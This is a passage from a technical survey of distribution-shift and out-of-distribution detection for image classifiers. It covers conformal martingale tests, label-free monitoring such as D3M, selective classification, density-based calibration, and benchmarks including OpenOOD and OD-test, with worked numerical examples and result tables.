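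With suitable thresholds, both detectors caught all 92 shifts and raised no false alarms in the other 108 drives. After the rain level passed 20, the VAE with ten reconstructions took an average of 18.7 frames (about 0.9 seconds) to detect the shift, and Deep SVDD with 20 images took 13.3 frames (about 0.7 seconds). Deep SVDD took 2.2 milliseconds to process each frame. The VAE took 37 milliseconds with ten reconstructions, but with 20 it took 75 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

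These results use thresholds found by a search rather than the 1/α rule, whose assumptions do not hold here. Successive video frames resemble each other, as Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge, so one odd scene produces a run of small p-values. In an ordinary drive, a speed-limit sign that the VAE reconstructed poorly raised the score until the car passed it. The VAE's reconstructions of one image also resemble each other. Cai and Koutsoukos also omit the added 1s from their p-value formula, so a score above every calibration score has a p-value of 0, which would make the wealth infinite.

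### Repairing the guarantee

Reusing the same calibration set makes the p-values dependent, even when the images are independent. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, if the calibration scores happen to be low, all later p-values tend to be too small. A test that bets against uniform p-values could then signal a shift when none has occurred.

Older martingale tests add each new input to the reference set, which avoids the error that comes from relying on a fixed sample. But after a shift, the set also takes in shifted inputs, so later ones begin to look normal. In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) keep the reference set fixed and apply a penalty to each bet to account for error in the reference data.

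Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate the dependence exactly. The n calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 intervals. If Nⱼ of the first t − 1 inputs fell into interval j, the next one falls there with probability

(1 + Nⱼ) / (n + t)

With 99 calibration scores, the first input has a 1% chance of exceeding all of them. If 3 of the first 20 inputs exceed them all, the chance for the next input rises to 4/120, or 3.3%, even without a shift, because the highest calibration score was probably low by chance. Betting against these corrected probabilities keeps the bound on false alarms without a penalty.

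They tested the method on CIFAR-10 images with severe artificial corruptions, scoring each image by its softmax entropy. With 20 calibration images, their test detected 80% of the shifts after 28 corrupted images. The version with a growing reference set needed 176, and the method of Shaer and colleagues did not reach 80% within 5,000. With 50 calibration images, their test needed 20 corrupted images, the version with a growing reference set needed 40, and the method of Shaer and colleagues needed 94.

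A test that bets on scores moving up or down can miss a change in their spread, just as a comparison of averages can. When Kuang and Xia widened a bell curve by half without moving its centre, such tests almost never detected the shift within 1,000 inputs. A bet on whether scores fall in the tails or the middle detected it nearly every time, and splitting the initial wealth between the two kinds of bet made it possible to detect both kinds of shift. Kuang and Xia also prove that a calibration set of fixed size limits what any test of this type can detect, even with an endless stream.

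Late shifts can take longer to detect, because a test can lose wealth on bad bets during a long period before the shift and then has to win it back. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) divides the initial wealth among many bettors, each of whom starts betting at a different time, so a bettor who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. With 1,000 reference images from ImageNet and a stream of 8,000 clean images followed by severely corrupted ones, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues. For any test that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time before the shift.

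### Alarms for harmful shifts only

A detected shift may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between MNIST's own training and test images, partly because the handwritten sixes lean further to the right in the training set. To check for harm, they trained a second classifier to separate old images from new ones, then compared the original classifier's answers with the true labels of the images that looked most clearly new. They found no harm, but this check requires someone to label those images.

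*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor that uses disagreement between models instead of labels. The classifier's last layer produces a normal distribution for each logit instead of a single value. The main prediction averages over these distributions, while random draws from them give alternative predictions. If many draws disagree with the main prediction, it is less certain.

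D3M is calibrated on many groups of held-out in-distribution (ID) inputs. For each group, it draws several alternative sets of labels, finds the share of labels in each set that differ from the main predictions, and stores the largest share. In use, it does the same with a group of new inputs and raises an alarm if the result exceeds, for example, 90% of the stored values. Suppose three sets of labels for 50 inputs differ from the main predictions on 4, 7 and 5 inputs. The result is 7/50, or 14%, so D3M raises an alarm if 90% of the stored values are below 12%. D3M keeps only the classifier and the stored values, not the training data.

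Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newer CIFAR-10 test set called CIFAR-10.1, and tissue images from different hospitals. The table shows the percentage of shifts detected with 10 and 50 inputs at a false-alarm level of 10%. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, needs the training data and retrains models during each test.

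| Method | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Tissue, 10 | Tissue, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | 13 | 46 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 87 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 11 | 66 | 5 | 4 | 16 | 89 |
| Detectron | 24 | 82 | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 |
| D3M | 38 | 69 | 40 | 74 | 89 | 99 |

On CIFAR-10.1, the first two methods raised alarms about as often as they would without a shift, while D3M detected most of the shifts with 50 inputs. But its results varied greatly between training runs. On the heart-disease records with 50 inputs, the standard deviation was 33 points.

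Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records to test whether D3M ignores harmless shifts. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell on later records, and D3M raised few alarms. A second model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, did worse as the share of patients from other age groups grew, and D3M detected this change about as well as the best competing methods. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) has the same goal and uses martingales that adapt to mild covariate shifts and raise an alarm for harmful ones.

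D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change, and a harmful shift may not produce disagreement. The alternative predictions all use the same feature vector and differ only in the last layer. If the network gives an unseen animal the same features as a known one, the predictions will agree on the wrong label and D3M won't flag the shift. Like any method that uses only the inputs, D3M will also miss a concept shift.

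## Turning a novelty score into confidence in a prediction

People who use a classifier usually want to know whether its answer is right. A novelty score measures how unusual the input is, which is only loosely related. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs, of which 90 are familiar and 10 show known objects in fog, and it mislabels 6 of the familiar ones and 4 of the foggy ones. Rejecting every foggy photograph removes 4 mistakes, but it also discards 6 correct answers and leaves the 6 mistakes on familiar photographs. Those 6 photographs might be ambiguous, like a digit that could be a 1 or a 7.

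A confidence score has two separate uses. It can rank predictions by reliability, or it can give each prediction a probability of being correct. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence for every image has correct probabilities on average, but its confidence scores don't distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. Dividing a classifier's accurate probabilities by ten would preserve their ranking but make each one ten times too low.

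### Declining to answer

Selective classification, in which the classifier declines to answer when its confidence is too low, needs only a ranking of inputs by confidence. Its two measures are coverage, the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers.

Suppose 10 of 100 predictions are wrong. If the classifier rejects the 20 predictions with the lowest confidence, and 6 of those are wrong, 4 mistakes remain among the other 80. Coverage is then 80%, and the risk falls from 10% to 4/80 = 5%. Rejecting 20 predictions at random would remove about 2 mistakes and leave the risk at about 10%. A perfect ranking would remove all 10 mistakes by rejecting only 10 predictions.

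The risk–coverage curve plots the risk at every coverage, and the area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages. For example, if five predictions, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the risks after answering one, two, three, four and five of them are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.20. Moving the first mistake down one place would lower the average to 0.13. A more accurate classifier also has a lower AURC, so AURC can fall without any improvement in the confidence scores.

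Choosing a threshold means deciding how many correct predictions to reject in order to catch mistakes. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025) set a very cautious threshold in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*. They averaged the softmax outputs of each class's correctly classified training images, and accepted a new output only if it was closer to this average than any known mistake was. This rule necessarily rejects every known mistake, but new mistakes can still fall within the threshold, and a single very confident known mistake would shrink the accepted region to almost nothing.

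### Multiplying softmax by a familiarity score

An early way to use a summary was to let it scale down the classifier's output. Spigler (2017), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, trained a denoising autoencoder alongside the classifier and multiplied every class probability by

c(x) = exp(−(α/D) · ||x̂ − x||) · Γ(x)

Here D is the number of pixels, x̂ is the reconstruction and α sets how quickly the score falls. For a 784-pixel digit with α = 20 and a reconstruction error of 5, the exponential is about 0.88, so a softmax probability of 0.95 becomes 0.84.

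The factor Γ corrects the score at the low point between two clusters, which a denoising autoencoder also leaves unchanged. At such a point the log-density curves upwards, and the autoencoder's output changes faster than its input. Spigler therefore measured

γ(x) = the average over all pixels of (∂x̂ᵢ/∂xᵢ − 1)

and set Γ to exp(−βγ) where γ is positive and to 1 elsewhere. For the two clusters of width 1 centred on −3 and 3, with noise of variance 0.01 and β = 10, Γ is about 0.46 at the midpoint and 1 at either centre.

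The main test measured how often meaningless images could fool digit classifiers. A second network adjusted an image step by step to raise the classifier's output for a chosen digit, and an attempt succeeded if the confidence passed 90%. All 200 attempts succeeded against a plain network, but none did against the version with the autoencoder. However, those attacks did not use the autoencoder's score. When the attacks targeted the combined score directly, with a threshold of 99%, 1% succeeded.

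The protection lowered confidence on familiar images much more for clothing than for MNIST digits. The share of test images that the network classified correctly with at least 90% confidence fell from 99.2% to 98.1% on MNIST, but from 90.9% to 77.8% on Fashion-MNIST. Multiplication can only lower confidence, so it also lowers confidence on familiar images that reconstruct poorly. Spigler warned that the score "was not designed as a probability estimate". The work is now mainly of historical interest.

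### Agreement with training neighbours

The labels of nearby training examples are more direct evidence of whether an answer is right. Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Papernot and Frosst describe in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, finds the k training examples closest to a new input at each layer of the network, then counts how many have a label different from the one being considered.

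Suppose the method uses four layers and k = 5, and 17 of the 20 neighbours are cats and 3 are dogs. Then 3 neighbours disagree with the label "cat" and 17 disagree with "dog". The method compares these counts with the number of neighbours that disagree with each held-out example's true label. If 250 of 1,000 held-out examples have more than 3 disagreements and only 1 has more than 17, the conformal p-values are 0.25 for "cat" and 0.001 for "dog". The method answers "cat" with a credibility of 0.25. This credibility means that a quarter of the held-out examples had more disagreement, so 3 disagreements is quite ordinary. It is not the probability that "cat" is right.

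Disagreement among neighbours can reveal an ambiguous digit, such as one that could be a 1 or a 7, that novelty scores miss. Papernot and Frosst report that when a digit classifier was given printed letters, credibility was low throughout the set, though many of the letters received medium or high softmax confidence. On adversarial images of traffic signs, most softmax confidences were above 0.9, while credibility was mostly around 0.2. An attacker who knows the method can still alter an image so that its first-layer features move towards those of the wrong class, though many of the resulting images looked ambiguous.

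The trust score, another early method, uses distances instead of counts. It divides an input's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class. If these distances are 6 and 2, the score is 3. Near a boundary between classes, the score falls towards 1.

Neither measure replaces a novelty score, because both can be high for an input far from all the training data. The nearest neighbours of such an input may still all share one label. The trust score depends only on the ratio of two distances, so distances of 60 and 20 give the same score of 3 as distances of 6 and 2.

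### Autoencoder attractors

Another early approach repeatedly feeds an autoencoder's output back in as its input. If the autoencoder has been trained for a very long time, an image close to a training example tends to settle on that example or a similar one, called an attractor. In *Autoencoder Attractors for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dias Da Cruz, Taetz and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar images settle less consistently.

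One method trains an autoencoder with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, and keeps dropout on at test time. Each run picks one set of units to switch off, passes the image through the autoencoder twice, and classifies the latent code from the second pass. The uncertainty is the entropy of the average class probabilities from 20 runs. It is high if the runs end at examples of different classes.

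The table compares this method with two standard ones, a classifier run 20 times with dropout and an ensemble of ten separately trained classifiers. The figures are AUROC in per cent, first for separating wrong answers from right ones on ordinary test images, then for detecting CIFAR-10 photographs as OOD.

| Training data | Task | Attractors | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Own errors | 79.9 | 90.1 | 85.8 |
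| | OOD | 88.2 | 91.2 | 91.5 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Own errors | 81.0 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| | OOD | 93.9 | 88.7 | 91.6 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Own errors | 77.6 | 84.0 | 83.7 |
| | OOD | 77.5 | 74.9 | 77.6 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Own errors | 85.1 | 89.3 | 84.6 |
| | OOD | 91.4 | 81.2 | 76.3 |

On traffic signs, attractors scored ten points higher than dropout at detecting OOD images but four points lower at detecting errors. Dropout was better at detecting errors on all four datasets. These results are only roughly comparable because the methods use different classifiers, which make different errors. The attractor method also needed 25,000 training passes through the data, compared with 1,000 for the competing methods.

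### Filtering predictions by embedding density

Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, tested whether closeness to the training data predicts correct answers. They used a separate, already trained network to turn all 1.28 million ImageNet-1K training images into feature vectors, called embeddings. Their rule accepts a classifier's prediction for a new image if at least N training embeddings lie within a cosine distance L of the image's embedding. For example, with N = 3 and L = 0.3, the rule accepts the prediction for an image whose three nearest training embeddings lie at distances of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.28, but would reject it if the third distance were 0.35.

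They applied the rule to six ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, the small network ShuffleNet-V2, and three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT. They compared embeddings from three versions of DINO-V1, two of its successor DINO-V2, and MobileNet-V2. They chose N on three quarters of ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the same classes, and kept the rest as an internal test. The external test used about 10,000 images from ObjectNet, a harder collection of photographs, limited to classes it shares with ImageNet.

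Raising L accepts more images, so each value of N traces a curve of accuracy against coverage. The study measures the area between this curve and the accuracy without filtering, from 10% to 100% coverage, as a share of the largest possible area. If A is the accuracy without filtering and G is this normalised gain, the average accuracy over that range of coverage is

A + G(1 − A)

An even average from 10% to 100% corresponds to discarding 45% of the images. The table uses the larger DINO-V2, the best embedding model. The last column is approximate because it applies the formula to the reported averages.

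| Test images | Classifier | Accuracy, all images | Normalised gain | Average accuracy with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | DeiT-Base | 69.6% | 0.449 | 83% |
| ImageNet-V2 | ResNet-101 | 68.7% | 0.410 | 82% |
| ImageNet-V2 | ResNet-50 | 67.6% | 0.446 | 82% |
| ImageNet-V2 | DeiT-Small | 66.6% | 0.431 | 81% |
| ImageNet-V2 | DeiT-Tiny | 58.2% | 0.408 | 75% |
| ImageNet-V2 | ShuffleNet-V2 | 53.8% | 0.379 | 71% |
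| ObjectNet | DeiT-Base | 26.9% | 0.214 | 43% |
| ObjectNet | DeiT-Small | 22.9% | 0.188 | 37% |
| ObjectNet | DeiT-Tiny | 15.2% | 0.119 | 25% |

Filtering helped every classifier. The normalised gain was much smaller on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-V2, though the gain in percentage points was about the same for the two larger DeiT models. On average, most accepted ObjectNet predictions were still wrong. The gains on ObjectNet also varied widely between groups of classes. For DeiT-Base, the mean gain was 0.214, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

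The gain depended heavily on the embedding model. ResNet-50's normalised gain on ImageNet-V2 was 0.189 with MobileNet-V2, which has the longest embeddings, and 0.446 with DINO-V2. Kazanskii and Kasianov attribute most of DINO-V2's advantage over DINO-V1 to its training set of 142 million varied images. Combining several embedding models gave only 0.344. Most embedding models worked best with N = 1, a single close training image, while the larger DINO-V2 worked best with N between 7 and 60.

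The study compares embedding models with one another but never filters the same predictions by softmax confidence, so it shows that familiarity is related to correctness, but not that this rule beats that standard baseline or adds anything to it. The rule also does not use the classifier's answer. If two classifiers give different labels to an image close to the training data, the rule can accept both, even though at least one must be wrong.

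As an OOD detector, the same nearest-neighbour distance separated ImageNet-V2 from ImageNet with an AUROC of 58.7%, not far above chance, and ObjectNet from ImageNet with an AUROC of 85.1%. The energy score of a ResNet-101 reached 90.0% on ObjectNet. The filter worked best on the test set that was hardest to distinguish from ImageNet, so sorting typical images from atypical ones can help even when there is hardly any shift to detect.

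### Judging errors and OOD inputs together

A classifier in use can receive OOD inputs and also misclassify ID ones, so Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, evaluate the two problems together. Their system has one score for whether the input is ID and another for whether the prediction is correct, and it accepts the prediction only if both scores reach their thresholds. An accepted OOD input counts as a mistake, as does an accepted wrong prediction.

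Suppose a test contains 100 ID and 50 OOD images, and the system accepts 85 of them: 75 ID images with correct answers, 3 with wrong ones and 7 OOD images. Coverage counts only ID images, so it is 78%, and the selective risk is 10/85, or 11.8%. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, 75/85. Recall is the share of ID images with accepted, correct answers, 75/100. The F1 score, which balances the two, is

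F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.81

The paper's first measure, DS-F1 (DS for "double scoring"), is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds. The second, DS-AURC, is the average of the lowest risk achievable at each coverage. Neither can be worse than the result with one score, because the second threshold can always be set low enough to accept everything.

The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The table first gives the AUROC of five scores for OOD detection alone. It then gives the average risk on ID and OOD images together, for each score by itself and with softmax confidence as the second score. All figures are percentages, with near-OOD before far-OOD. ReAct caps unusually large activations before the classifier computes its logits.

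| Score | AUROC | Average risk alone | Average risk with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.8 / 79.3 | 20.3 / 36.8 | 20.2 / 36.8 |
| Energy | 81.1 / 80.6 | 20.6 / 34.6 | 19.8 / 34.2 |
| ReAct | 80.7 / 81.5 | 21.4 / 33.6 | 20.0 / 33.1 |
| kNN | 80.5 / 80.9 | 22.1 / 34.7 | 19.7 / 33.5 |
| ViM | 73.4 / 79.1 | 27.1 / 35.9 | 19.8 / 32.1 |

The average risk depends on how many OOD images a test contains, so the near and far figures aren't comparable. On near-OOD images, kNN detected OOD images almost as well as softmax, but its average risk was nearly two points higher, probably because it ranks the classifier's own mistakes less well. Adding a detector to softmax lowered the near-OOD risk by at most about half a point. The gains on far-OOD images were larger, and the largest came from adding ViM, one of the weaker scores on its own.

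Li and colleagues also report that near-OOD DS-F1 fell from 67.5% to 47.3% when they used ViM to judge the answers and softmax to judge novelty. They conclude that good OOD detectors can be bad at detecting ID errors. But a prediction has to pass both thresholds, so swapping the roles of the two scores should change nothing. The drop probably comes from how the software searched for thresholds, and the table above supports their conclusion better.

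Changes to training can also help either error prediction or OOD detection while harming the other. SURE, a training recipe designed for predicting errors, lowered the average risk on ID images from 6.2% to 4.5%, partly by raising accuracy, but it also lowered AUROC for far-OOD images from 79.3% to 74.2%. The paper's revised recipe, SURE+, improved both, to 3.9% and 83.0%. Its main addition was training on images mixed with unrelated textures and patterns.

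All the double-score results use the best thresholds for the test data, which nobody knows in advance. In one experiment, Li and colleagues chose thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then tested them with MNIST. Using two scores gave an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% for softmax alone and 24.9% for ReAct alone. With the best thresholds for MNIST, two scores would have reached 31.9%. Using the CIFAR-10 thresholds therefore lowered F1 by 5.9 points, more than the 1.1 to 1.6 points gained by adding a second score.

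### What it takes to read a score as a probability

A confidence score is calibrated if, among predictions with confidence p, a share p is correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If 60 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and another 40 have an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%, the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

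No novelty score is a probability of being correct until someone has compared it with labelled predictions. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) makes this comparison using both softmax confidence p and closeness d to the training data. It estimates how densely the correct held-out predictions fall around each pair (p, d), written f₊, and does the same for the wrong ones, f₋. Bayes' rule then gives

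P(correct | p, d) = f₊ / (f₊ + γf₋)

where γ is the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of correct ones. With 900 correct and 100 wrong predictions, γ is 1/9. At a point where f₊ = 0.5 and f₋ = 1.5, the probability of a correct answer is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.167) = 75%.

This confidence is a real probability only for inputs like the held-out ones. Suppose the inputs given 80% confidence are half daytime photographs, of which the classifier gets 95% right, and half night photographs, of which it gets 65% right. The score is calibrated, because the average accuracy is 80%. If nine in ten photographs with that score are now taken at night, accuracy drops to 68%, although the classifier is no worse at either kind. The shift has changed the mix of inputs that receive the same score. New classes reduce accuracy more, because every answer for them is wrong. If 1,000 in-distribution inputs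 share a score that is right 90% of the time, and 200 inputs from unknown classes arrive with the same score, accuracy falls to 900/1,200 = 75%.

Calibration would still hold after a distribution shift if the score captured every property of an input that affects the chance of a correct answer, and if how those properties affect that chance stayed the same. Adding density to softmax confidence may bring a score closer to meeting these conditions, but it can't guarantee that they hold.

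### Adjusting softmax by density

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a constant T fitted to held-out ID data. With logits of 2 and 0, softmax gives the first class a probability of 88% for T = 1 and 73% for T = 2. The classifier's answer stays the same because the scaling doesn't change the ranking of the classes.

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, replaced the constant with a different temperature for each input:

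S(x) = w₀ + Σₗ wₗsₗ(x)

Here sₗ is the distance from the input to its kth nearest training example at layer l. They fitted the weights on ID images alone and didn't allow negative weights, because those would raise the confidence of outliers. Suppose the method uses only one layer, with a weight of 2, and w₀ is 1. If two images both have logits of 2 and 0 but are at distances of 0.2 and 1.0, they get temperatures of 1.4 and 3, and so confidences of 81% and 66%.

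The tests used 18 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity. The table shows the ECE, in points, averaged over clean and corrupted images.

| Data and classifier | No correction | Temperature | Temperature with density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 34.4 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 23.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
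| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Ordinary temperature scaling accounted for most of the improvement, and density added between zero and five points. For the vision transformer, a temperature fitted to clean images slightly increased the average error, and the density term only reversed that increase. Better calibration also improved OOD detection only slightly. With the DenseNet-169 and photographs of classes outside ImageNet, the AUROC rose from 84.9% to 85.5%.

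*Density-Softmax* (2023) multiplies the logits by the density of the feature vector, so the class probabilities become equal as the density approaches zero. With logits of 4 and 0, a density of 0.1 lowers the confidence from 98% to 60%. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) extends density-based temperatures to 3D object detection, where it adjusts both the class probabilities and the uncertainty about each object's position.

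Using density to correct confidence has worked less well on real shifts than on artificial corruptions. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks, with shifts such as new hospital scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places. Adding the density correction of Tomani and colleagues clearly helped on mammograms, made some calibrators worse on stained tissue, and changed little on several other datasets.

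Roschewitz and colleagues got better results with a cruder method. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data used to fit the temperature, with about one texture for every ten ID images. For single models, this improved calibration under shift on every dataset, even for medical scans that look nothing like the textures. The textures probably help because they raise the temperature, which lowers confidence on all images. Lower confidence improves calibration on shifted images, where classifiers are usually overconfident, but on several datasets it made calibration noticeably worse on ID images.

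The texture images often made results worse in ensembles of three models. Calibrating each model with ordinary temperature scaling before averaging their probabilities worked better. Starting from a large pretrained network also improved calibration under shift, whichever correction was applied afterward.

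## How the methods are tested against one another

The same kind of summary can score well or poorly depending on the test. Ruff and colleagues trained autoencoders on one MNIST digit at a time, used the other nine as OOD data, and got an average AUROC of about 90%. Yoon and colleagues trained theirs on nine digits, used the tenth as OOD data, and got an average of 67.7%. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, trained an autoencoder on all ten digits, took OOD images from other datasets, and found it almost perfectly accurate. The networks also differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of ID and OOD data.

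### One class or all of them

*Benchmarking deep networks for out-of-distribution detection* (Cottier, 2020) separates tests that divide one dataset by class from tests that add a second dataset. In the one-class protocol, an extreme case of dividing by class, the detector trains on a single class and treats all the others as anomalies. Researchers repeat this for each class and average the results. Most image tests of Deep SVDD and its successors use this protocol. In the multi-class protocol, all of a classifier's classes are in-distribution, and the out-of-distribution images come from other datasets.

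A photograph of a truck is an anomaly for a detector trained on ships, but an ordinary input for a CIFAR-10 classifier. A one-class detector for CIFAR-10 also learns from only 5,000 photographs of one class, while a detector that uses a classifier's features benefits from 50,000 labelled photographs of ten classes. Deep SVDD averaged an AUROC of 64.8% on CIFAR-10 under the one-class protocol, and Zhang and colleagues measured 90.6% for kNN on near-OOD images under the multi-class protocol. Because the tasks and training data differ, the 26-point difference does not show that kNN is the better method.

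Dividing a dataset by class has two advantages. All the images come from the same source, so a detector can't succeed by picking up differences in resolution or compression. Images from the excluded classes also have no valid label among the remaining classes, because the dataset's designers made the classes mutually exclusive. Leaving out each class in turn, however, requires training one model per class, which is manageable for ten classes but not for ImageNet's thousand. Zhang and colleagues add that such splits make the problem smaller, and that a classifier with six classes is a poor substitute for one with hundreds.

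A second dataset avoids those limits but can make the test too easy. Cottier found that results can depend heavily on how researchers preprocess the OOD images. Zhang and colleagues exclude two popular sets of resized images, one of scenes and one from TinyImageNet, because obvious artefacts make them trivial to detect. Such artefacts may partly explain some of the very low error rates in older papers, including Zhou's FPR95 of 0.5% on resized scenes.

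### OpenOOD

*OpenOOD v1.5* fixes the datasets for the multi-class protocol, so that different papers can report comparable numbers.

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 20 other TinyImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 20 other TinyImageNet classes |
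| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |

Zhang and colleagues removed images of ID classes from the OOD datasets, including 1,203 from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from the scenes. In every near-OOD group, they also included at least one dataset from the same source as the ID data. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from one larger collection of tiny photographs.

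The benchmark reports AUROC, FPR95 and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Its main results are AUROCs averaged over each group of datasets. For tuning, Zhang and colleagues set aside some ID images and some OOD images whose classes never appear in the OOD test data. This is stricter than the practice in several earlier papers, which chose their settings on the test data itself, but the tuning images still come from the same collections as some of the test images. Cottier objects to tuning on a separate part of the test dataset because it does not show how well a detector performs on OOD data from an unanticipated source.

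The table gives AUROC, in per cent, for some of the detectors. ASH removes or rescales a network's activations according to their size and then scores the logits.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
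| kNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH is the worst of the six methods on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. Its lead on ImageNet depends on using a ResNet-50 as the classifier, and it does much worse with transformers. Training the ResNet-50 with AugMix, a method that mixes altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC by four points to 82.2%. This gain is larger than ASH's lead over the softmax baseline with ordinary training.

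Mahalanobis, kNN and ViM are the only summaries in this table that describe where the training features lie. *OpenOOD v1.5* contains no autoencoder that reconstructs images, no normalizing flow and no Deep SVDD. Zhang and colleagues explain that the benchmark assumes a classifier, that generative methods need their own architectures and training, and that nobody had yet shown them to work at the scale of ImageNet. The best-known comparison therefore doesn't show how these three methods rank against summaries of the classifier's own features. Papers on newer detectors such as SAID use many of the same ImageNet test sets and also compare mostly with other post-hoc methods.

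A harder version, called full-spectrum detection, adds corrupted photographs, drawings and other unusual renderings of known classes to the ID test images. Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet, and the softmax baseline fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The detectors responded to the change in appearance, which counts as a false alarm in this test.

### Tuning on one kind of OOD data and testing on another

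Shafaei and colleagues had already examined the tuning problem in 2018. They trained an ordinary binary classifier to separate a source (ID) dataset from one OOD dataset. It was almost perfect on held-out images from the same two datasets, but when the OOD images came from a third dataset, its accuracy averaged only 68%. Half of the test images were ID, so guessing would give 50%. If the classifier still identified nearly all the ID images correctly, it detected only about 36% of the OOD images.

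Their procedure, OD-test, therefore uses three datasets. The method first fits its summary to the source's training images, then uses held-out source images and a second dataset to choose its threshold and any other settings. Its score is its accuracy at separating the source's test images from a third dataset. Shafaei and colleagues repeated this for every compatible combination, which gave 308 experiments per method.

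OD-test is stricter than a comparison of AUROCs because it uses a single threshold. Suppose ID images score between 0 and 2, the second dataset scores between 8 and 10, and the third scores between 3 and 4. A threshold of 5 separates the first two datasets perfectly but accepts every image in the third. The accuracy is 50%, although the AUROC for the third dataset is 100%. A threshold of 2, set from the ID scores alone, would have separated the ID images from both other datasets. Some of the low accuracies in OD-test may therefore be due to badly placed thresholds rather than poor rankings.

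Low accuracy was widespread, though, and the methods averaged roughly 60% to 78% on the larger and more varied images. The autoencoder that did so well on MNIST lost accuracy quickly on more complex datasets. PixelCNN++ likelihood did worse than guessing in some settings, consistent with the failures of likelihood that Nalisnick and colleagues reported the same year. Distances to the nearest training images worked better on raw pixels than on the latent codes of autoencoders. Variety seemed to matter more than size, since accuracy fell sharply for most methods when the source changed from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but ten times as many classes. All the methods compared here are now old, so the numbers are of historical interest, but the warning about tuning still applies.

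### When the classifier changes, so does the winner

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested whether the best detection score depends on the classifier. They compared 22 scores on a VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. They trained the VGG-13 in three ways, which differed in the loss and in how the network learned to produce a confidence estimate. The in-distribution datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet. They used only in-distribution images for all tuning.

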